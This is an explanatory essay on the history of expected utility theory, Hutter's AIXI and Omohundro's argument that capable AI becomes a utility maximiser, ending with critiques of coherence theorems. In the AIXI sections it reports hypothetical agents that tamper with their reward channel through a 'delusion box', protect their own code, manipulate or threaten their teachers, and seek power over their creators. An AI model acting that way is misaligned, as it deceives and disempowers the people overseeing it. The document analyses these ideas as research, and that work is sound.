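# Origins of the hard-maximiser picture of AI and the later turn to mild optimisation

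## Expected utility and the idea of a maximising agent

A hard maximiser is an agent that scores every action or plan open to it and carries out the one with the highest expected score, however small its lead. For about two decades, much of the writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence modelled very capable machines as agents of this kind. Mild optimisation, also called soft optimisation, is a later family of proposals in which a system pursues a goal well enough without searching for the best possible score. Both ideas start from expected utility theory, an account of choice under uncertainty that goes back to eighteenth-century mathematicians. Economists made it their standard model in the twentieth century, and AI researchers borrowed it from them.

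The theory has few parts. An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A utility function, u, gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. P(o | a) stands for the probability of outcome o given action a. The expected utility of an action is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

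EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility calculation with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has an expected utility of 5, because the outcome is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Under expected utility theory, the walker should therefore take the umbrella.

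The best choice depends on more than the order of the utilities. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 8, 4 and 2 instead. Their order is the same, but the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The choice changes because the middle outcome was halfway between worst and best in the first version and is only a third of the way up in the second. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, preserves these relative positions and so never changes the choice. For example, if we triple the first set and add 7, the umbrella still wins, by 22 to 19. *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song's lecture slides for Berkeley's introductory AI course, contrasts this with programs that plan for the worst case, where any numbers in the right order will do.

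Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* traces the theory to a puzzle that led mathematicians to distinguish utility from money. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and collects one écu if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The expected payment is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that satisfaction grows more slowly than wealth, perhaps as its square root. On that assumption the game is worth about as much as a certain payment of three écus. Daniel Bernoulli published the first full version of the theory ten years later. Distinguishing utility from money solves the puzzle only partly, because the expected utility is still infinite if each prize has twice the utility of the last.

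UMass Amherst's *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), another set of course slides, raises the question of why an agent should take an average at all, rather than add up the cubes of the utilities or minimise the worst possible loss. One reply is that someone who takes the same independent gamble many times will almost certainly end up with an average gain close to its expected value. This is a good reason to use the rule at a roulette table, but it gives little support for using it to choose a career, which people do only a few times. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a justification that does not depend on repetition.

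### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

They started from an agent's preferences between gambles and asked what those preferences must be like for a utility function to exist. The modern statement has four axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C, at the right odds, is exactly as good to it as B.
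- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is and for any p above zero.

For every agent that satisfies all four axioms, there is a function u such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. With finitely many outcomes, the proof constructs u directly. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The outcome's utility is p. The first walker is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even chance of the best or worst outcome, so carrying it has utility ½; for the second walker it has utility ⅓. By independence,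 we can replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble, which leaves a single overall chance of the best outcome. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, and the agent prefers the gamble for which it is higher.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, so the theorem determines u except for its scale and zero point. If one agent has a utility of 10 and another has a utility of 5, those numbers therefore don't show which of them cares more.

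The list of four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) came later than the theorem. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, found that the 1944 book never states independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed it implicitly by mixing whole classes of equally good gambles, whereas modern treatments mix single gambles. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published the axiom in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the resulting confusion in 1952. Some confusion remains, as when Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, credits the theorem to completeness, transitivity and continuity alone. The theorem also needs independence, which is mainly responsible for its expected-utility form and is the axiom critics most often attack.

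The other axioms have critics too. Warren Quinn challenged transitivity by imagining a man wired to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, who receives $10,000 for every step up and can never turn the dial back. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. It seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before it, but also to prefer 0 to the agony of 1,000, whatever he has earned, and those preferences are not transitive. Critics of completeness point out that people often have no considered view about which of two very different options they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on rival theories, still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as open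 challenges. One common defence of the axioms is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. That argument later became a main support for the claim that capable machines would be maximisers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, under stronger assumptions. This matters for AI because a machine in an unfamiliar setting has to rely on its own probability estimates.

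Neither theorem describes how an agent makes its choices. For example, a walker might take an umbrella whenever the chance of rain, p, is above ½. A second walker might maximise expected utility, assigning 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to carrying one and 0 to getting wet. The second walker takes the umbrella when 5 exceeds 10 × (1 − p), which is also when p is above ½. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart, even though the first walker uses no utilities, does no multiplication and compares no options.

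According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have made the same point against arguments that use the axioms to draw conclusions about an agent's mind. They object that an agent may be representable by a probability function and a utility function without having either. The same agent can also be described in other ways, including some on which it fails to maximise expected utility. Moscati goes further and treats expected utility as an "as-if" model of decision-making. The axioms therefore justify a description of an agent's choices, but claims about how the agent produces them need separate evidence.

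The axioms also don't restrict what the agent cares about. Both a miser and a parent who would rather die than let a child die can satisfy all of them.

### How AI adopted the theory

Economists used expected utility to describe or advise people, and AI researchers later used it to specify agents they meant to build. Naudé quotes the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman, who described the goal as "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

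Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, became the field's standard textbook and taught generations of students the idea of a maximising agent. It defines a rational agent as one that responds to each possible sequence of percepts (everything it has perceived so far) with the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given that evidence and its built-in knowledge. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University reproduce the definition and add "memorize this definition!" Because the standard is expected performance, an agent that chose well on its evidence but was unlucky still counts as rational. When the performance measure is a utility function, the definition becomes the principle of maximum expected utility. Russell and Song teach this principle alongside some awkward questions, including where utilities come from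 and what to do if none fit the agent's behaviour.

For a program written to this specification, being representable as a maximiser is nearly the same as being one, because the programmer writes the utility function u, the probabilities and the comparison of expected utilities into the code.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward signal, adopted the same form. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the standard account by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which an agent's "sole objective" is to maximise its total reward over time. The system learns a policy, which maps what it observes to what it does, or to the probabilities of what it does. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, so policies replace single actions and total reward replaces utility.

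Naudé extends the parallel to nearly every score in machine learning, counting loss functions as utility functions with the sign reversed. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not imply that a trained network calculates or maximises anything of the kind when it runs. Engineers use the loss function to score the network's outputs during training.

### What is scored and how hard the system searches

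The textbook definition combines two decisions that a designer can make separately. The first is the objective, which is what the system scores. The second is the strength of the search, which is how many options the system compares and how firmly it commits to the highest-scoring one.

Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so the objective is usually a measurable stand-in, or proxy. The notes from Simon Fraser University give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up. A clever enough robot might repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. With the same proxy, the robot's behaviour can get worse as its search gets stronger. If it compares ten ordinary routes across the carpet, the top-scoring route is probably also the most thorough clean. But if it compares every sequence of movements its motors allow, the top-scoring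 sequence involves dumping dirt so that it can be picked up again.

Argmax is the choice rule that takes the option with the highest score. Applied to every available action or plan, it is the strongest possible form of search, because it leaves no option out and lets any lead, however small, decide the choice. If the chance of rain is 51%, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4.9, so the maximiser always takes it. At 49%, leaving it scores 5.1, so the maximiser never takes it. For exact ties, the course text *Making decisions* recommends picking at random, partly because this limits the loss from small errors in the utilities. Such errors surely matter for near-ties too, but argmax offers no protection against them.

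Nothing forces a designer to go that far. Real machines have finite computing power anyway, and the economist Herbert Simon had argued in the 1950s that real decision-makers settle for options that are good enough. Naudé describes a formal treatment by Felix Leibfried and Daniel Braun in which the agent starts with a default strategy p₀, a set of probabilities over its actions, and moves to a better strategy p subject to a cap:

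D_KL(p ‖ p₀) ≤ B

The left-hand side is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, here in nats. B stands for the computational resources available.

In the umbrella example, changing the cap changes the strength of the optimisation while the utilities stay the same. Let the chance of rain be 0.6 again, and let the walker's default be to take the umbrella half the time. If B is 0, the walker must keep to the default, and the average utility is 4.5. With a cap of 0.1 nats, the walker can take the umbrella about 72% of the time, which raises the average to 4.72. At 0.69 nats, the walker can always take it, which is argmax, and the average reaches 5.

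### Chronology

- 1944: John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the expected utility theorem
- 1950: Jacob Marschak and John Nash, the independence axiom in print
- 1954: Leonard Savage, subjective expected utility
- 1955–1956: Herbert Simon, satisficing
- 1995: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the textbook rational agent
- 1998: Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the standard textbook on reinforcement learning
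- 2000: Marcus Hutter, AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a maximising agent
- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, "basic AI drives"
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*
- 2016: Jessica Taylor, quantilizers; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "mild optimization"
- 2017: Paul Christiano and colleagues, reinforcement learning from human preferences
- 2022–2026: trained language models as the main object of study

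## AIXI, the maximiser written as an equation

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that maximises expected reward in a world it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 and expanded it into a book in 2005. No computer can run it, but writers on AI risk took it up because it gave them an exact specification of a hard maximiser to reason about when no real machine came close to being one.

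In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter held that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence come down to maximising some utility function. An expected-utility agent needs such a function and a set of probabilities, but he observed that designers usually have neither, because they don't know in advance the goal or the world in which the machine will work. He replaced the unknown utility function with a reward signal that reaches the agent from outside, and the unknown probabilities with an average over every world a computer could simulate. He claimed the result was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

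### The equation, term by term

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle k the agent performs an action, aₖ. The environment then returns an observation, oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward, rₖ, which is a number. An agent playing chess might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The exchange continues for a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing each action in one line:

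aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. In it, q is a program and U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Each program is a hypothesis about the world that takes the agent's actions and outputs the observations and rewards that would follow. The last sum runs over all programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular continuation. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating programs that get an observation wrong. Random worlds need no special treatment, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

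Each surviving program q has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The scheme comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, published in 1964, and is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) motivates it with a familiar kind of test question, which asks what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58. People don't answer 58, and AIXI would not either, because the polynomial takes a longer program to write down and so gets less weight.

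The square brackets hold the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. To their left, sums alternate with maxima. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each max picks the agent's best action given what it has learned by then. The sums and maxima must therefore follow the order of events. Hutter compares this to the way chess programs search ahead, with an average in place of the opponent's best reply. Before every move, AIXI searches to the end of its life in this way, and the outermost arg max selects the first action of the best plan.

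Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling to sum to 1. Action A gives a reward of 0.6 under both programs. Action B gives 0.7 under the first and nothing under the second. With one cycle left, A's expected reward is 0.60 and B's is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. AIXI picks A every time it faces this choice, although the difference is only 0.04 and B is better under the more probable program. If B gave 0.76 instead of 0.7, its expected reward would be 0.608, and AIXI would pick B every time.

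With two cycles left, the answer changes even at the original payments. If the agent starts with B, it learns which world it is in. It can then repeat B if B paid, or switch to A if it did not, for an expected total of 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.24. If it starts with A, it learns nothing and gets a total of 1.20. AIXI therefore tries B first. It needs no separate rule telling it to experiment, because the alternating sums and maxima already include the value of information.

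### Intelligence as expected reward

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked with Hutter to turn this picture into a definition of intelligence. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalised it as a score for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Ten extra bits of complexity divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

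Legg and Hutter checked the measure against a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it earns reward in one rather complex environment and fails in almost all the others. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward scores higher than Deep Blue. The learner's score rises if it remembers two steps instead of one, and rises again if it looks two steps ahead, because it can then climb a playground slide in order to ride down. AIXI has the highest possible score.

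On this scale, an agent becomes more intelligent only by collecting more expected reward. An agent that could earn a reward of 1 in some environment but stops trying once it reaches 0.9 scores lower than an otherwise identical agent that carries on, so mild optimisation counts as a loss of intelligence by definition. Anyone who accepts the measure and expects machines to become ever more intelligent will expect them to approach AIXI, at least in how much reward they collect.

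The measure gives less support to the hard-maximiser picture than this suggests. Legg and Hutter derived it from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top rank is not an independent discovery. They also placed no restrictions on an agent's internal workings, so a device that scored well by following fixed habits would count as just as intelligent as one that got the same score by comparing every plan.

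The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without a weighting of this kind, there is no single score, because different weights would rank the same agents differently. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) keeps the measure and states that other agents may beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward when simple environments are given more weight.

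### Taking over the reward

Hutter meant the reward signal to keep people in charge. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he explains that humans will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong. But the equation contains only the reward numbers the agent receives, and an agent that can affect how those numbers reach it can raise them without doing what its teachers want. According to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

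In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, set out the argument formally. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent can program the box to change what it will observe, including its reward. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to there being such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p × 1, because the agent can set its reward to the maximum. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, even if we generously assume full reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

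p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that can honestly earn half the maximum reward needs to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and one that can earn 0.9 of it needs to be about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as necessary, so the result is the same whenever the honest reward is below the maximum.

Ring and Orseau asked the same question about three other agents, which differ from AIXI in what they maximise. An agent that tries to reach a certain pattern of observations programs the box to display that pattern. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly makes the box output something predictable. Both stop observing the real world as a result, whereas the reward maximiser can fake its reward and leave its other observations intact. The third agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, has no lasting use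 for the box, because output it has written itself contains nothing new. They present these conclusions as informal arguments, not theorems.

The first analysis assumed that nothing could harm the agent. The second allowed the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case of the second, the reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because its reward is already fixed at the maximum and only losing its code could lower it.

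Hutter disagreed, at least at first. His 2012 survey imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and asked whether it would take "drugs", meaning hack its own reward system. He answered "Likely no", because the robot would die and so lose its long-term reward. That reasoning covers an agent that neglects itself, but not Ring and Orseau's second case, in which the agent protects its survival and also gets the false reward. The survey also raises the possibility of the robot manipulating or threatening its teacher to obtain more reward. By 2025 Hutter's view was closer to that of the critics. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give.

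Some researchers tried to repair the agent by changing what it maximises. Bill Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world, so that fooling its own senses would not increase its utility. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* says that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may die trying to dry their hair.

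Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, rejected reward as the goal. In Dewey's view, a reinforcement learner in the real world can only aim at its expected reward, which is not what people want from it. He defined a "value learner", which starts out uncertain about which utility function it should maximise. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about the right function, and the agent learns the function and maximises it. The difficulty then lies in defining evidence. For example, an agent might arrange evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve. Everitt (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, addressed a problem of this kind for agents that treat reward as evidence about the utility function. The proposal restricts the agent's actions by a condition on its beliefs, so designers need not list every forbidden form of tampering.

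Hibbard, Dewey and Everitt changed the objective but kept the search for the highest score. They worried about a special case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target under strong optimisation. A similar failure in trained models is now called reward hacking.

### Uncomputability and the choice of machine

AIXI is uncomputable because no procedure can find the shortest program for every world, or even determine in every case whether a program will go on producing output. Hutter calls it "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there would be no way to confirm that it had settled.

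Hutter always acknowledged this, and in his original paper he offered a bounded version, AIXItl. It considers only programs up to length l that take at most t steps per cycle, and uses mathematical proofs to decide which of them to trust. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, which is about 10³⁰ times t even for programs of 100 bits, so the bounded version is computable but no more practical. A later approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models borrowed from data compression, and used random sampling instead of a full search. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without being given the rules. It had no way to tamper with its reward in those games, so they don't test Ring and Orseau's predictions.

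The intelligence score can't be computed exactly either, so Legg and Veness (2011) approximated it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *From AGI to ASI* finds such approximations somewhat encouraging because they suggest that the score can rise steadily with more computing power and data.

The choice of reference machine, U, would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. Legg and Hutter replied that switching from one universal machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But a few bits can still change which action an agent that uses argmax chooses. If the second program in the earlier example were 6 bits long on another machine instead of 5, the weights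 would become 8/9 and 1/9, B would score about 0.62, and AIXI would switch from A to B even with one cycle left.

More evidence could correct a difference like that. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of reference machine do lasting damage, a result that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) summarises. If the starting weights are bad enough, AIXI never comes to act optimally and keeps following some fixed policy as long as that policy yields tolerable reward. Suppose that 99% of the weight falls on worlds where any departure from the policy ends all reward forever. On a scale from 0 to 1, departing is then worth at most 0.01. If AIXI expects more than that from following the policy, it never departs, so it never finds out that departing would not have ended all reward. Hutter's phrase "unbiased agent" is therefore hard to defend without some way of saying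 which reference machines are unbiased.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter's formal model represents the agent and the environment as separate Turing machines with "mutually inaccessible work tapes". They exchange only actions, observations and rewards, so the world can't damage the agent's memory, interrupt its reasoning or take it apart. Ring and Orseau called this assumption strong and unrealistic. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, they pointed out that AIXI's perfect record of its past results from this assumption, since a real machine stores its memories in hardware that its surroundings can alter.

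Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two MIRI researchers, later made the criticism the starting point of *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same materials. AIXI is not computable but considers only computable hypotheses, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI. The delusion-box work only partly addresses this problem, because even when Ring and Orseau placed the agent's code inside the environment, they left an infinitely fast computer outside to run it.

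One reply from Hutter's side is that AIXI already represents its own death in a rough way. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of what comes next can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. On this reading, death is worth zero future reward. Adding the same constant to every utility normally changes nothing, but here it can change the agent's choices, because the constant is added to rewards received while alive and not to the value of death.

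Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which shifting every reward by the same amount changes which action is better. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2 but has a one-half chance each time of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. Rewards count for ½ in the first cycle, ¼ in the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1, while always choosing action 2 is worth ⅔, so the safe action is better. Subtracting 3 from every reward makes the safe policy worth −2 and the dangerous one −⅓, so the agent does better by risking death at every step.

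Wyeth and Hutter mainly aim to define AIXI without relying on rewards. Their version assigns a utility to each possible history of actions and observations, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. They hope that letting users specify the goal separately will help with alignment. They must then decide how to treat histories that break off early. If breaking off means death, someone has to assign a utility to every unfinished history. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead, and assuming the worst about how the history would have continued. When rewards are non-negative and can be zero, the ordinary reward-maximising AIXI is a special case of this approach. They add that ignorance alone does not justify such pessimism.

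For some utility functions, no policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and gets utility 1 − 1/t for pressing it at time t. It should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to a history's utility. This doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box. If a utility function depends only on the observations in the history, the agent can still do well by faking them, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did.

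## The argument that capable systems become utility maximisers

AIXI is a maximiser because Hutter wrote maximisation into its definition. In 2007 and 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that other machines would become maximisers even if nobody had designed them that way. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improvement causes systems to converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. He thought this would happen whether they started as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

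1. The system has a goal and chooses actions that it expects to achieve it.
2. It can change its own software or hardware, and can predict at least some of the effects.
3. Unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility, there are situations in which it would lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Omohundro called these weaknesses "vulnerabilities".
4. More resources help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities.
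5. Later versions of the system will also change themselves, and their changes are likely to serve its present goal only if it has made that goal clear. It therefore has a reason to state the goal explicitly.
6. A self-improving system will therefore come to represent its goals as a utility function, and will behave approximately like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about vulnerabilities. In a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro explained why he preferred this claim to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A machine that developed in some complicated way need not satisfy any particular set of axioms, but if it loses space, time, matter or usable energy by violating them, it has a reason to change.

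Omohundro contrasted this with evolution, which removes irrational habits only in situations that animals meet. He gave the example of a bird that spent a month attacking its reflection in his car's bumper. Its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers, so natural selection had not removed the habit. He argued that a self-improving machine could search for such weaknesses and remove them before anything exposed them.

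*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave in March 2008, uses a chess robot that should also play draughts to explain why explicit goals are needed. Whenever the robot can play either game, it needs some way to weigh one against the other, and a utility function provides this. Omohundro doubted that designers could stop a machine from improving itself. If they gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build another program to run the changed version. But he conceded that the machine would remove its irrationalities only if this did not take too many resources, and *The basic AI drives* (2008) concludes only that its actions would approximate rational economic behaviour.

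### How a money pump works

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and $100.

- It pays $1 to swap A for C, which leaves $99.
- It pays $1 to swap C for B, which leaves $98.
- It pays $1 to swap B for A, which leaves $97.

The agent has A again and is three dollars poorer. After 33 cycles it has one dollar left. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. No utility function over A, B and C fits the agent's preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

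Circular preferences can waste an agent's resources even without a dishonest trader. Omohundro imagined someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. That person would keep driving around the bay, using up time and energy.

Reversing any one of the three preferences stops the pump. If the agent comes to prefer A to C, for example, it ranks A first, B second and C third, and refuses every swap once it has A. The argument therefore gives the agent a reason to rank the options consistently, but no reason to choose a particular ranking.

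### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) extends the argument from rankings to probabilities and the relative sizes of utilities. Yudkowsky relies on the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and no better in any other way. For example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than if she had made no trades. Her mistake was to value an orange at 4 apples in the first trade and at 2 or 3 in the others.

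A similar example concerns an agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails. Someone offers it 0.8 of an apple if the coin lands heads and 0.8 of an apple if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and is certain to lose 0.2 of an apple.

Yudkowsky illustrates the independence axiom with an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x, the first preference requires 1 > 0.9x. The second requires 0.45x > 0.5, which is equivalent to 0.9x > 1, so no value of x satisfies both.

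To show how these preferences can lose a person money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million. It starts on the certain million, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets the selected option or nothing. Before the toss, the options amount to a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to the second. If the toss goes well, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move it back.

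This loss depends on the person choosing afresh after the toss. Someone who keeps to the original plan pays one penny and gets the gamble they preferred at the start. They still violate independence, but this trick does not exploit them.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that such examples are not proofs and described them as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He also noted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He concluded that if people can't see a powerful machine making self-defeating choices, they can treat it as having probabilities and a utility function. Omohundro had made the stronger prediction that such a machine would contain an explicit utility function.

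### Incomplete preferences

The argument relies on a result that many writers on AI risk have stated as a theorem: an agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) checked the theorems they cited and found that none shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to expected utility without mentioning dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

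Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness. A money pump can give an agent a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but the agent can avoid them without ranking every pair of options.

Such an agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar, a gap that completeness rules out.

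This person might be vulnerable to a money pump too. They start with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers them the album in exchange, and they might accept because they have no preference between the two. The trader then offers the egg without the dollar for the album, and they might accept again, which would leave them a dollar poorer. This could happen even if they knew about both offers in advance.

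However, their preferences do not force them to accept both trades. They could follow a policy of never choosing an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, they would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without ever requiring it to act against its preferences.

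The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it gives up A for a later choice between B and C. The policy could force it to act against its preferences only if B were worse than A, so that the policy ruled B out, and C were worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse and kept A.

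A commenter on Thornley's essay objected that some coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. If an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, and nobody can pump money from it, then the switches it would pay for can't form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is not enough to show that the agent maximises expected utility. By the end of the exchange they agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated.

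The strongest money pumps for the other axioms also depend on completeness. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, assumes completeness when arguing for transitivity, independence and continuity. If an advanced AI could have incomplete preferences, those arguments would not apply to it as they stand.

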